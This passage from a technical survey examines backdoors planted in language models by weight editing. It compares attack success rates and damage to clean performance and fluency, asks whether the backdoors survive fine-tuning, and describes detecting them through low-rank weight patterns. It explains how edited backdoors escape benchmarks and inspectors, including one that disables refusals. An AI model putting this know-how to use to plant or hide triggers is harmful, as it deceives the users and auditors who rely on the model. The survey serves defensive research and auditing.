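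The method does not work at every layer. Ideally, off-topic questions score close to zero and receive almost none of the planted vector. In some layers, on-topic and off-topic questions instead score on opposite sides of zero, so an off-topic question receives the planted vector with its sign reversed. These edits often still succeeded, but they push the model away from "No." on off-topic questions, a change in behaviour that a count of false triggers would not include. In a few layers, off-topic questions had the larger scores, and the method was generally useless there. Grimes and colleagues found at least one suitable layer for each of their eight subjects, but they could not predict which subjects or layers would work.

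### What the topic backdoors cost

The test set had 250 questions on each subject. A reply counted as a success only if it was exactly "No.", which none of the unedited models produced. Grimes and colleagues measured clean performance with the Open-LLM score, an average over a standard set of tests. The table gives the attack success rate followed by the Open-LLM score, averaged over the eight subjects. "Off-topic examples" are the additional 50 questions on other subjects.

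| Method | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.0 / 53.5 | 0.0 / 69.6 | 0.0 / 65.7 |
| Topic edit | 94.8 / 53.4 | 87.9 / 69.8 | 76.4 / 65.4 |
| Topic edit, off-topic examples | 89.7 / 53.2 | 88.7 / 68.4 | 91.1 / 62.7 |
| Logit anchoring, off-topic examples | 93.6 / 52.8 | 92.4 / 69.5 | 38.1 / 65.4 |
| Fine-tuning, off-topic examples | 89.1 / 38.0 | 88.7 / 63.2 | 84.7 / 65.0 |
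| Rank-one LoRA, off-topic examples | 73.3 / 39.6 | 89.1 / 66.3 | 84.5 / 46.0 |
| Layerwise poisoning, off-topic examples | 99.2 / 30.9 | 96.3 / 43.3 | 97.3 / 31.2 |

Without off-topic examples, the topic edit changed the score by at most 0.3 points, and in one model the score rose. With them, all three scores fell, by 0.3, 1.2 and 3.0 points. The extra examples also raised the success rate by almost 15 points in Mistral but lowered it by 5 in Gemma. Mistral was the model in which Grimes and colleagues had the most trouble finding good topic directions. Its two results suggest that a less distinct direction forces a choice between a backdoor that often fails and one that does some damage to the model, though a single model is weak evidence for this.

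The comparison with logit anchoring, the training method that penalises departures from the original outputs, weakens the claim that only editing can insert a backdoor with little damage to general performance. In Gemma and Llama, logit anchoring kept the Open-LLM score within 0.7 points of the original and planted the backdoor at least as reliably as the edit with off-topic examples did. The large losses from the fine-tuning methods compared with BadEdit therefore do not show that training always causes such losses. Logit anchoring was much slower, however, taking between 555 and 828 seconds where the topic edit took 18 to 22. In Mistral it kept the score level, but the backdoor worked only 38.1% of the time, despite working on every training example.

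Ordinary fine-tuning was faster than the edit, taking 8 to 15 seconds, but it lowered Gemma's score by 15.5 points. Grimes and colleagues also tested LoRA, a training method that restricts the weight change to a few directions. They restricted it to one, so that, like the edit, it made a rank-one change to a single layer, yet Gemma's score still fell from 53.5 to 39.6. Two changes of the same form, aimed at the same behaviour, can therefore have very different side effects. LoRA finds its two vectors by training on a hundred examples, without using information about the rest of the model's inputs, whereas the edit's formula includes the covariance of ordinary keys.

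Grimes and colleagues also tested how much text that covariance requires. The usual 100,000 Wikipedia passages can take hours to process for one layer of a 7-billion-weight model, whereas 100 passages take a few seconds. When they repeated Meng and colleagues' factual edits on GPT-2 XL with only 100 passages, the model rated the true answer more likely for 75.3% of neighbouring facts, almost the same as with the full sample. With 10 passages the share fell to 30.2%, which indicates that the covariance does protect neighbouring facts when it is estimated from enough text.

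Grimes and colleagues report that fine-tuning, layerwise poisoning and logit anchoring all had high false-trigger rates on the questions about other subjects. The results above do not measure these errors. With logit anchoring in particular, a model could keep its Open-LLM score and still answer "No." to many harmless questions.

The Open-LLM score is also hard to call "clean" because its tests include exam questions on physics, chemistry, computer science and psychology, which are four of the eight triggers. A perfect chemistry backdoor should fire on the chemistry questions and lower the score a little. The scores stayed nearly constant, so the backdoors may not have fired, perhaps because the exam questions are formatted differently from the chat questions used to find the direction. Or they may have fired without affecting the marks. Tests like these often compare the probabilities a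 model gives to a fixed list of answers, and a model about to reply "No." can still rank the right option first. Sorting the results by subject would help to distinguish these explanations. With a trigger word, the tester can be nearly certain that an ordinary benchmark contains no triggered inputs.

### Edits on newer models

Several papers from 2026 measure how weight edits that do not follow the ROME family's formulas affect performance on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues used a model to devise the edits, and clean accuracy rose by an average of 0.29 points over its 18 sessions. When they tested each backdoor on reviews from a different site, it still worked on 97.55% of triggered reviews, and clean accuracy rose by 0.22 points. The trigger in these experiments was a short string and the output a single label, so the results extend BadEdit's to new text but not to more complex behaviour.

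*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) also had general-purpose language models edit other networks directly, and found that the effect on performance varied by network. An edit to a pretrained Qwen model raised its clean accuracy from 72.70% to 73.40%, while edits to two fine-tuned versions lowered theirs by 0.29 and 0.19 points. Editing a small image classifier lowered its clean accuracy by 1.43 points and raised its false-trigger rate from 1.11% to 1.76%. The classifier's loss may reflect a small network's limited spare capacity, but a difference in how image classifiers and language models process input would explain it equally well.

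### Planting an exact text

In MEGen, the model could finish its passage in any words. An attacker who needs an exact text faces a harder problem. Grimes and colleagues found that longer or more complex target texts made it harder to find a value vector, and they had to change the search procedure to keep its results stable. The reason is probably the sum of log-probabilities above. One vector, added at one position, has to raise the probability of every improbable token in the text, including those generated long after that position.

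Planting the start of a reply does not guarantee the rest of it. *DualEdit* reports that in edits meant to override safety training, the planted behaviour often stopped partway through the reply.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, argue that edits like those in MEGen and Concept-ROT lose exact control over individual tokens as the planted text gets longer. Their method rewrites neurons in one layer, one for each token of a fixed output. They applied it to models of 8, 27 and 31 billion weights, which are larger and more recent than the models in the BadEdit and MEGen experiments.

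For two of these models, they report the average KL divergence between the original and edited models' next-token predictions on inputs without the trigger. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, it was 0.0024 to 0.0026. For the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Terminal, it was 0.018 when they fitted the edit to a small set of examples and 0.0022 when they used about a hundred times as many. In their tests, neither model produced the planted output on any input without the trigger.

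Pinsker's inequality converts these divergences into limits on changes in probability, which are easier to judge. If two distributions have a KL divergence of $D$, measured with natural logarithms, the probability of any event differs between them by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. That limit is 3.3 percentage points for a divergence of 0.0022 and 9.5 for 0.018. These are upper limits on the average change at each token, and the typical change in the probability of the most likely token could be far smaller.

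However, the KL divergence between two models' whole replies is the sum of the divergences at each token, so it reaches 2.2 for a reply of 1,000 tokens at 0.0022 each. A typical reply from the original model is then about nine times as probable under that model as under the edited one ($e^{2.2} \approx 9$). The two models would often write different replies, even with the same random choices. The edited model's replies are not necessarily worse, and a harmless change such as storing the weights less precisely can have the same effect. But a tester who compared only single next tokens would see almost no difference, while an agent that writes thousands of tokens in a session has many points at which a small difference could affect its output.

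The planted output in these experiments was short, because a text of $P$ tokens needs about $P$ edited neurons. Six or seven neurons were enough here, and the edited layer of the 8-billion-weight model has more than 12,000. At the same rate, a fixed text of 500 tokens would take about 4% of that layer. Each rewritten neuron also loses its earlier function, as in Sutton and colleagues' stealth edits, and an editor who needs hundreds of them will run short of neurons that the model can do without. Performance on clean inputs should therefore fall as the fixed text gets longer, though Zeng and colleagues' figures for six or seven tokens do not show how fast. This limit does little for security, since a command of a few tokens can do great harm when an agent carries it out.

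## Measured damage to general ability and fluency

Researchers who edit models to correct facts have checked for side effects more widely than attackers have. They found that a few models wrote gibberish after one edit and many failed after several hundred. These results are consistent with the near-zero loss of ability that attackers report, because a backdoor takes only one small edit, which the attacker can test and discard if it damages the model. The results also show that the usual tests can miss serious damage, especially to a model's writing.

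### Two measures of fluency

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 70 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely tokens. Narrow damage barely changes perplexity. Suppose an edit makes one token in every thousand a thousand times less probable and leaves the others unchanged. The average negative log-probability per token rises by only 0.007, so the perplexity rises from 70 to about 70.5.

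The n-gram entropy used in the ROME and MEMIT papers instead measures variety in the text the model itself writes. A tester counts the two-word and three-word sequences in the text, computes $-\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k)$ for each length, where $f(k)$ is sequence $k$'s share of all sequences of that length, and takes a weighted average of the two results. Here are four invented texts of nine words each.

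| Text | Two-word entropy | Three-word entropy |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the mat near the door | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| the doctor the doctor the doctor the doctor the | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| "medicine" nine times | 0 | 0 |
| door the near mat cat on the sat the | 3.00 | 2.81 |

Repetition lowers the score, as intended. But the last text, which is the first with its words shuffled into nonsense, gets exactly the same score. *See the Unseen* (2024) similarly objects that the measure rewards diverse words and does not capture fluency in the ordinary sense.

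Meng and colleagues also report a consistency score, which compares the words in the model's text about an edited subject with those in Wikipedia articles about things that share the new property. If an edit changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model's text about him should resemble articles about people in medicine more closely. A successful edit raises this score, and only a fall below the starting value suggests damage.

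### Fluency after one edit and after ten thousand

The table combines results from the ROME and MEMIT papers, both by Meng and colleagues. The entropy scores appear to be in hundredths of a bit. GPT-NeoX has 20 billion weights.

| Model and edits | Entropy before | Entropy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one ROME edit | 626.6 | 621.9 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
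| GPT-J, one ROME edit | 621.8 | 620.1 | 29.8 | 43.0 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 facts with MEMIT | 622.4 | 619.9 | 29.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-NeoX, 10,000 facts with MEMIT | 620.4 | 606.4 | 29.3 | 36.9 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 ROME edits in sequence | 622.4 | 589.6 | 29.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 facts by fine-tuning | 622.4 | 293.9 | 29.4 | 15.9 |

A single ROME edit lowered entropy by less than 1%, but such a small drop is weak evidence that the model is undamaged. After 10,000 ROME edits (fifth row), GPT-J's entropy had fallen by only 5%, yet its text had almost nothing in common with the reference articles, and it preferred the new answer to the old one only about half the time. A tester who looked only at the answers would have rated the fine-tuned model in the last row very highly, because it preferred the new answer 99.4% of the time, but its writing had broken down into repetition.

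Human readers noticed a loss of fluency that the entropy score did not reflect. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare text from models edited with ROME and with a restricted form of fine-tuning, using 50 facts. The volunteers were 1.3 times less likely to pick ROME's text as the more fluent, although the entropy scores on GPT-2 XL were almost the same, at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for fine-tuning. That comparison did not include an unedited model, but *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) did. Its raters scored the unedited model's passages above ROME's on almost every quality except agreement with the edit and keeping to the topic.

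### Single edits that break a model

A single ROME edit, inserting the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, left GPT-J unable to write coherent text. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) searched for more such cases. They used four editing methods to apply thousands of factual edits to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2, restoring the original model before each one. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000.

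Only ROME caused collapses, and only on CounterFact. Of that dataset's 21,919 edits, 77 broke GPT-2 XL, 85 broke GPT-J and 21 broke Llama 2, a rate of at most 0.4% for any model. In the worst case, GPT-J's perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391. The model's scores on two multiple-choice tests fell to the level of guessing, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero.

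Yang and colleagues chose perplexity because running full benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long. They checked it against benchmarks on 23 edited versions of each model and found that benchmark scores fell as perplexity rose. The older measures, entropy and a test on unrelated facts, were less reliable. One collapsed version of GPT-2 XL, with a perplexity of 6,275, had an entropy score of 612 and passed the test on unrelated facts. Another version failed that test despite a normal perplexity of 68.

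The cause was the mismatched-key error in ROME's released code. Yang and colleagues later found that Llama 3 and Mistral avoid most such collapses only because their software puts a special token before every input, which keeps the edited subject out of first position. Removing that token made them collapse. Llama 2's failures involved subjects ending in a full stop and remain unexplained, but the corrected code prevented them too. Sudden collapse after one ROME edit is therefore mostly a solved problem, but many edits still cause slower damage.

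### Decline over many edits

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested how damage accumulates by drawing four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact edits and applying each set one edit at a time. About every ten edits, they retested the model on four language tasks, such as recognising paraphrases, with 200 questions per task. With ROME, the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at the tasks, then abruptly lost nearly everything. This sudden loss came after anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits.

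A single "disabling" edit caused each sudden break. When Gupta and colleagues applied the same edit to an unedited model, it broke that model too. These edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did, which is consistent with the coding error. But *Rebuilding ROME* treats gradual decline as expected even without disabling edits, so correcting the error prevents the sudden breaks but not the gradual decline.

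Models edited with MEMIT lasted longer. GPT-J kept its scores on the four tasks until about 1,400 edits, when it broke down, though no single edit caused this. GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases well before it broke down. A score near 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of almost three points, so these tests would not reliably detect a small loss after the first few edits, which is the kind that matters for a backdoor.

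In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested four editing methods on three models and eight tasks, including arithmetic, dialogue and summarising. With ROME, scores fluctuated and drifted downwards as edits accumulated. Larger batches of MEMIT edits also did more harm in most cases, even when applied all at once. A single edit with a method that rewrites individual "knowledge neurons" reduced the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task. The ROME results may partly reflect the coding error, since the paper first appeared before anyone had published the correction.

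Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the weight changes. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their value. After 15 edits, the share was 72.8%, and the total absolute change was seven times as large as after one edit. The total would have grown about fourfold (the square root of 15) if the edits had pointed in unrelated directions, and fifteenfold if they had all pointed the same way. Successive edits therefore seem to partly reinforce one another, perhaps because their keys share components, and this would make the twentieth edit more harmful than the first.

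However, the size of a change cannot fully explain the damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) added random changes to the layers of a Qwen model, matched in size to those of an edit, and perplexity rose only from 9.80 to 9.90. A thousand real edits by LoRA fine-tuning raised it to 28.96. The direction of a change evidently matters a great deal, as the leakage formula implies.

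### How test conditions flatter an edit

Studies of editing usually report that around 96% of edits succeed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on ordinary questions that Llama-2-7B-Chat had answered wrongly, and the edited models got 38.5% right on average. Two methods from outside the locate-and-edit family lowered that average, but ROME reached only 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

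To find the reason, they changed the test conditions one at a time on Llama 3, using 3,000 questions. The figures are the percentage of successful edits. Each of the first four rows keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Model continues from its own words | 96.7 | 92.9 |
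| Another model judges the answer, instead of a count of matching tokens | 95.4 | 88.6 |
| Answer runs until the model stops, instead of to the correct length | 47.8 | 46.1 |
| As above, with task instructions in the prompt | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from letting the model keep writing after it has answered. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote Röntgen's full name over and over. Others added false or irrelevant remarks after the right answer. Some of this may be unrelated to editing, because a model without chat training often keeps writing after an answer. Giving the unedited model the same test, on questions it already answered correctly, would show how much.

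Results also depend on the choice of test questions. Gupta and colleagues edited facts using zsRE's question format, then tested the same facts by giving the model sentences to complete. About 70% of the edits that had worked in the question format failed on the sentences.

The same criticism applies to some backdoor results more than others. BadEdit's main tasks call for one word or a short phrase, so the attack success rate is weak evidence of what the model would write next. The criticism applies less to Concept-ROT, which counted a reply only if it was exactly "No.", so the model also had to stop in the right place.

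Yang and colleagues found that single edits had only minor effects on unrelated questions. But after 1,000 edits in sequence, the models answered just 0.1% of the edited questions correctly, even with the corrected version of ROME. MEMIT did best when it stored all 1,000 facts in one batch, but its success rate was still below 30%.

### Newer methods and newer models

Most later work tries to make long runs of edits safe, but a method tends to do better in the paper that introduces it than in later papers. AlphaEdit, which confines changes to directions the model hardly uses when processing sampled text, preserved most general abilities after 100 medical edits in *Beyond Memorization* (2025). In the same test, LLaMA models edited with MEMIT scored zero on arithmetic and trivia and sometimes produced random punctuation. But Anand found that 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B reduced its score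 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 62.75% to 27.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Similarly, *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, MOSE, preserves general abilities. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on long passages instead of short facts, again in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell substantially within 200 edits and nearly to zero by 500. RECT, the remedy that Gu and colleagues had proposed, failed within 100 edits. Long passages are a harder test than the one MOSE was built for, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other. Their different results suggest that the content of edits affects how many a model can take before its accuracy falls.

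Some recent results are much better. *HiEdit* (2026) reports strong performance after 20,000 edits to Llama 3, where earlier methods declined sharply after 5,000. In *FisherEdit* (2026), perplexity rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. Independent tests of either method would be more convincing, given the record of earlier methods.

MEMIT's results also look worse on other tests. GPT-J's entropy score was nearly unchanged after 10,000 MEMIT edits, but *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found substantial losses in arithmetic, sentiment and inference when MEMIT stored thousands of facts at once in Llama 2 and Mistral. Because the models differ, the choice of test may not be the only reason for the different results.

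Anand's experiments also uncovered a kind of damage that none of the usual tests measures. A model that can look things up must decide whether to believe a document that contradicts its memory. For each fact that the edits had not touched, Anand gave the model a passage $c$ with a question $q$ and computed

$$M = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q, c)$$

where $y_{\text{alt}}$ is a rival answer and $y_{\text{mem}}$ the one the model remembers. Before editing, this margin varied widely from fact to fact. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, its spread on false passages had shrunk to 62% of the original, and its size had become a poorer guide to whether the model had chosen correctly. When the model had to answer from retrieved documents, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4%, though every question came with one outdated and one deliberately misleading document, which is harsher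 than normal use.

MMLU fell by only 2.25 points in that experiment. With the gentler of two LoRA settings, the score was unchanged to four decimal places, even though perplexity tripled and the margins shrank almost as much as they had with MEMIT. All published MMLU scores are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests that the test had 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 points. An exact tie on such a test is weak evidence of no change, as is the tie on film reviews in BadEdit.

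These experiments mostly used models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion weights. Zeng and colleagues came closest to testing a current model when they attacked the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6. Their attack changed next-token predictions very little, but it inserted only one backdoor, so it cannot show how much editing a newer model could undergo without damage.

### Why attackers report so little damage

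The number of edits explains most of the gap. Yang and colleagues found that 107 ordinary ROME edits in sequence raised Llama 2's perplexity only from 37.25 to about 37.5. Its six benchmark scores each fell by 0.1 to 1.4 points. If 107 edits did so little damage, a loss of a few tenths of a point from one backdoor is unsurprising.

Backdoor triggers also avoid the conditions that led to sudden collapse. The edits that collapsed GPT-2 XL and GPT-J mostly had common one-word subjects at the start of a prompt. Attackers favour rare strings, which affect ordinary text less, and BadEdit places them at random positions. BadEdit and MEGen also use MEMIT's batch formula, which caused no collapses in the single-edit tests.

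An attacker can also choose which edit to release. Grimes and colleagues looked for a suitable layer for each topic, and the model in Liu and colleagues' experiments revised its edits after seeing their side effects. Audits, by contrast, typically apply hundreds of randomly chosen facts with standard settings and count every failure. Failed attacks are probably also less likely to be published. MEGen's 19-point loss on Baichuan2 is an exception, and it shows that a single backdoor can do serious damage when nobody discards the edited model.

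The remaining explanation is that attackers seldom test the model's writing. Li and colleagues measured neither perplexity nor n-gram entropy after BadEdit. Neither the general tests that Chen and colleagues used nor Concept-ROT's benchmarks grade prose, and MEGen's evidence on clean prose is the word overlap of its summaries. Han and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did measure perplexity, but none of these papers relies on human ratings of long untriggered passages, the test on which ROME did worse than its entropy score suggested. The small losses on short answers are credible, but there is much less evidence for the claim that the model writes as well as before.

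### How many backdoors could one model hold?

No experiment described here kept adding backdoors to one model until it failed. The best available substitute is the number of factual edits a model can take before it fails, but converting that into a number of backdoors is largely guesswork. BadEdit stores fifteen trigger keys for one backdoor. If each key counts as an edit, the results for factual edits convert to backdoors as follows.

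| Experiment | Edits | Outcome | Equivalent backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME on Llama 2, one at a time | 107 | Small losses | 7 |
| MEMIT on Llama 2, one at a time | 107 | MMLU subset down from 36.9% to 28.3% | 7 |
| MEMIT on GPT-J, one at a time | about 1,400 | Collapse | 93 |
| MEMIT on Qwen2.5, batches of 100 | 1,000 | MMLU down 2.25 points | 67 |
| MEMIT on Mistral, batches of 100 | 1,000 | MMLU at the level of guessing | 67 |

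The same number of edits left one model nearly intact and ruined another, so the type of model and method matters at least as much as the count. The conversion is also uncertain, and the figures in the last column could be too low or too high. Fifteen versions of one trigger's key have much in common, so storing them may disturb the model less than storing fifteen unrelated facts. In that case the figures are too low, perhaps by a factor approaching fifteen. They could be too high because a backdoor has to override the model's normal answer in any sentence, which may take a larger change than replacing one fact, and because several backdoors in the same layers could interfere with one another.

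The data are therefore not enough to estimate how many backdoors a model can hold. Some models could plausibly hold a handful of simple ones with losses too small for ordinary benchmarks to detect, but the data don't establish that any particular model could hold a hundred. An experiment could settle this by planting 1, 10 and 100 independent backdoors in the same model, both in one batch and in sequence, and measuring perplexity, long-form writing and false triggers at each stage.

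## Whether edits survive further training and can be found in the weights

People who download an open model often train it further on their own data. If that training removed edited backdoors, few would last long enough to be used, and the small losses of ability described so far would matter much less. Most backdoors survived further training in the attackers' own tests, but those tests used combinations of model and training method under which edited facts also survive. Other combinations erase most edited facts. Many edits also leave a recognisable pattern in the weights, so someone who inspects the weights may find a backdoor that benchmarks miss.

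### The attackers' own tests

Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their BadEdit models on the full clean training sets for SST-2 and AGNews. For their other two tasks they used Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and replies. Qiu and colleagues retrained MEGen models on clean SST-2 and AGNews data with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that freezes the existing weights in compressed form and trains a small addition to them. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

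| Backdoor and model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit, SST-2, GPT-2 XL | All weights, same task | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BadEdit, SST-2, GPT-J | All weights, same task | 100.0 | 89.34 |
| BadEdit, AGNews, GPT-2 XL | All weights, same task | 99.95 | 99.91 |
| BadEdit, AGNews, GPT-J | All weights, same task | 100.0 | 85.13 |
| BadEdit, CounterFact, GPT-2 XL | All weights, instructions | 99.84 | 99.92 |
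| BadEdit, CounterFact, GPT-J | All weights, instructions | 99.97 | 99.85 |
| BadEdit, ConvSent, GPT-2 XL | All weights, instructions | 96.40 | 82.50 |
| BadEdit, ConvSent, GPT-J | All weights, instructions | 96.92 | 84.39 |
| MEGen, SST-2, Llama-2-7B-Chat | QLoRA, same task | 100.0 | 91.62–94.03 |
| MEGen, AGNews, Llama-2-7B-Chat | QLoRA, same task | 99.80 | 94.70–98.20 |
| MEGen, SST-2, Baichuan2-7B-Chat | QLoRA, same task | 99.77 | 96.33 |

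Ordinary mistakes explain almost none of these planted answers. Unedited models that went through the same training gave the planted answer at most 0.13% of the time on the first three tasks, and 4% to 8% of the time on ConvSent. The retrained MEGen models had a false-trigger rate of zero.

Backdoors that Li and colleagues planted by training did much worse. One worked on 98.05% of triggered ConvSent questions in GPT-2 XL, but on only 14.42% after instruction tuning. However, these backdoors were trained on just fifteen examples, and Li and colleagues did not retrain the versions that used the full dataset. Backdoors planted by fine-tuning can be as durable as those planted by editing. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which tested 17 models with fine-tuned backdoors, one pass of clean fine-tuning left the success rate at 99%.

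### Why clean training seldom corrects a rare trigger

Clean training data contains no triggered inputs, so a model gets no penalty for answering them wrongly. The backdoor can affect the training loss only through what it leaks onto ordinary text. Let $\alpha$ scale a ROME edit, so that the matrix is $W + \alpha\Delta$, with $\alpha = 1$ just after the attack. For each token $i$ of the clean text, let $k_i$ be its key and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the matrix's output at that token. Then

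$$\frac{dL}{d\alpha} = \sum_i g_i^\top \Delta k_i = \sum_i \ell(k_i)\; g_i^\top r$$

where $r$ is the planted vector and $\ell$ the leakage factor. With the root-mean-square leak of 1/80 estimated earlier for an average key in GPT-2 XL, a typical clean token pulls on the edit about one-eightieth as hard as a triggered token with the same gradient would. These pulls also differ in sign and partly cancel. A low leak therefore also shields the edit from correction.

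Further training can still weaken the edit by accident, because it changes the layers below the edit, which produce the trigger's key, and the layers above, which turn the planted vector into an answer. Studies of edited facts suggest that these changes can have a large effect.

### Edited facts often fade

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts that GPT-2 XL knew well and then fine-tuned the model on web text, factual statements, film reviews or instructions. They first removed any training text that contained the main words of an edited prompt or its true answer, so the training could not correct the edit directly. The model still forgot edited facts faster than facts from pre-training, of which it recalled around 80% throughout fine-tuning.

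In one example, a ROME edit changed the model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 to "Apple", with a probability of 99.2%. During fine-tuning on web text, that probability fell to 29.7% after 0.4 epochs, 12.6% after 0.8 and 4.9% after 1.2. The most likely answer became "Intel" rather than the original "Microsoft". The model had assigned much higher probabilities to its edited facts than to its pre-trained ones, so a high probability right after an edit does not reliably indicate how long the edit will last.

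*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study and a better comparison for the backdoors. It tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of zsRE questions to which the model gave the edited answer, after 100 edits with MEMIT, whose formula BadEdit and MEGen also use. The models were fine-tuned on commonsense reasoning questions.

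| Model | No fine-tuning | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 80.00 | 58.37 | 81.16 |
| GPT-J | 99.07 | 88.79 | 97.95 |
| Llama 2 | 86.03 | 76.30 | 22.67 |

The attackers' results don't conflict with this study. In the study, edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J survived training of all the weights almost completely, and Li and colleagues ran that test on the same two models. In Llama 2, the same training erased about three-quarters of the edits. LoRA erased far fewer, and Qiu and colleagues tested their Llama 2 backdoors only with QLoRA. Neither group trained all the weights of a backdoored Llama model, which is the case where the study suggests a backdoor would be most at risk.

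Whether an edit survives also depends on the editing formula. When Cheng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with AlphaEdit instead of MEMIT, training all the weights cut success from 97.18% to 18.04%. Survival probably depends on the content of the training data too, since Wen and Zhang found that edits in GPT-2 XL faded when the model was trained on web text. Their ROME edits lasted best when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the edited statements. Li and colleagues retrained and tested their classification backdoors on the same task and in the same prompt format, which may have helped those backdoors last.

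Backdoors also survive more easily in classification tasks. A film-review backdoor only has to change the choice between two labels, so it may still work after further training weakens it, whereas an edited fact has to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary. The "Hungarian" backdoor also had to outscore every other word, yet it still worked more than 99.8% of the time after training on unrelated instructions. This is the best evidence that an edited backdoor can last longer than an ordinary edited fact. The strength of the edit may be one reason. Cheng and colleagues found that edits that survived fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal activations more than edits that fine-tuning erased. A backdoor may need a larger shift than a fact does, but nobody has compared the two directly.

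### Removing an edit on purpose

Fine-tuning that erases an edit does not necessarily restore the original answer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the model originally gave Paris as the city where an engraver worked. An edit changed the answer to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. Someone who fine-tunes a doctored model to remove a false answer could therefore end up with a different false answer.

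Cheng and colleagues also report that training only the edited layers of Llama 2 removed more edits than training all the layers. With 100 AlphaEdit edits, 66% still worked after training only the edited layers, and 98% after training all of them. With 1,000 edits, the figures were 57.8% and 90.55%. But the 98% and 90.55% are probably a mix-up, because they are identical to figures for GPT-2 XL in the main results. For Llama 2, the main results show that at most 66% and 56.9% of edits survived training of all the layers, in which case training only the edited layers would have no advantage.

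In Wen and Zhang's experiments on GPT-2 XL, edits faded most when the trained layers included the edited one. When they edited an early layer and trained only the layers after the fortieth of 48, edited facts lasted as well as facts learned in pre-training. Freezing the first forty layers helps explain this, because it leaves both the edited matrix and the keys that enter it unchanged.

Purpose-built defences do better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Lethe* (2025) reduced the success rate of backdoors planted with BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT to an average of 2.03% by acting on both the model's parameters and its inputs. In the same comparison, BEEAR, an earlier fine-tuning defence, reduced it to 9.09%. Both figures come from the paper that introduced Lethe, but even BEEAR's is far below the success rates the attackers reported after ordinary retraining.

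### Hidden from benchmarks, users or inspectors

A backdoor is hidden from benchmarks if test scores do not reveal it, which is easy when no test question contains the trigger. It is hidden from users if nobody sees the planted behaviour in normal use. PoisonGPT's false fact was hidden from a benchmark but not from users. Hiding a backdoor from inspection is harder, because an inspector can search through inputs or examine the weights.

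In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues described using fine-tuning to plant backdoors in models with 1 to 70 billion weights, including one kind that switched off the model's refusal to answer harmful requests. Compared with models fine-tuned on clean data, average accuracy hardly changed on three benchmarks, but on TruthfulQA it changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. Many strings other than the trigger also made the models comply with harmful requests, so an inspector could tell that something was wrong. Finding the trigger itself was much harder. Two searches that followed the model's gradients never found it, and the best method found it 42% of the time, even though the testers knew what behaviour to look for. An edit may not have the same side effects as fine-tuning, but it does leave other evidence.

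### What a low-rank change looks like

Suppose an inspector subtracts the original matrix from the edited one and gets

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 3 & 6 & -3 \\ -2 & -4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row is a multiple of $(1, 2, -1)$. A rank-one edit always produces this pattern, and a batch edit with $N$ keys produces rows that are all combinations of at most $N$ rows. Ordinary training of all the weights would be extremely unlikely to produce such a pattern in a matrix with thousands of rows. The pattern does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor, since a legitimate factual correction has the same form and LoRA also makes low-rank changes.

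Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, showed that the pattern also reveals what the editor changed. They were studying a privacy risk, that someone could recover personal data which a developer had edited out, but they note that auditors could use the method to look for backdoors. For a ROME edit, multiplying the difference by the covariance $C$ of ordinary keys gives

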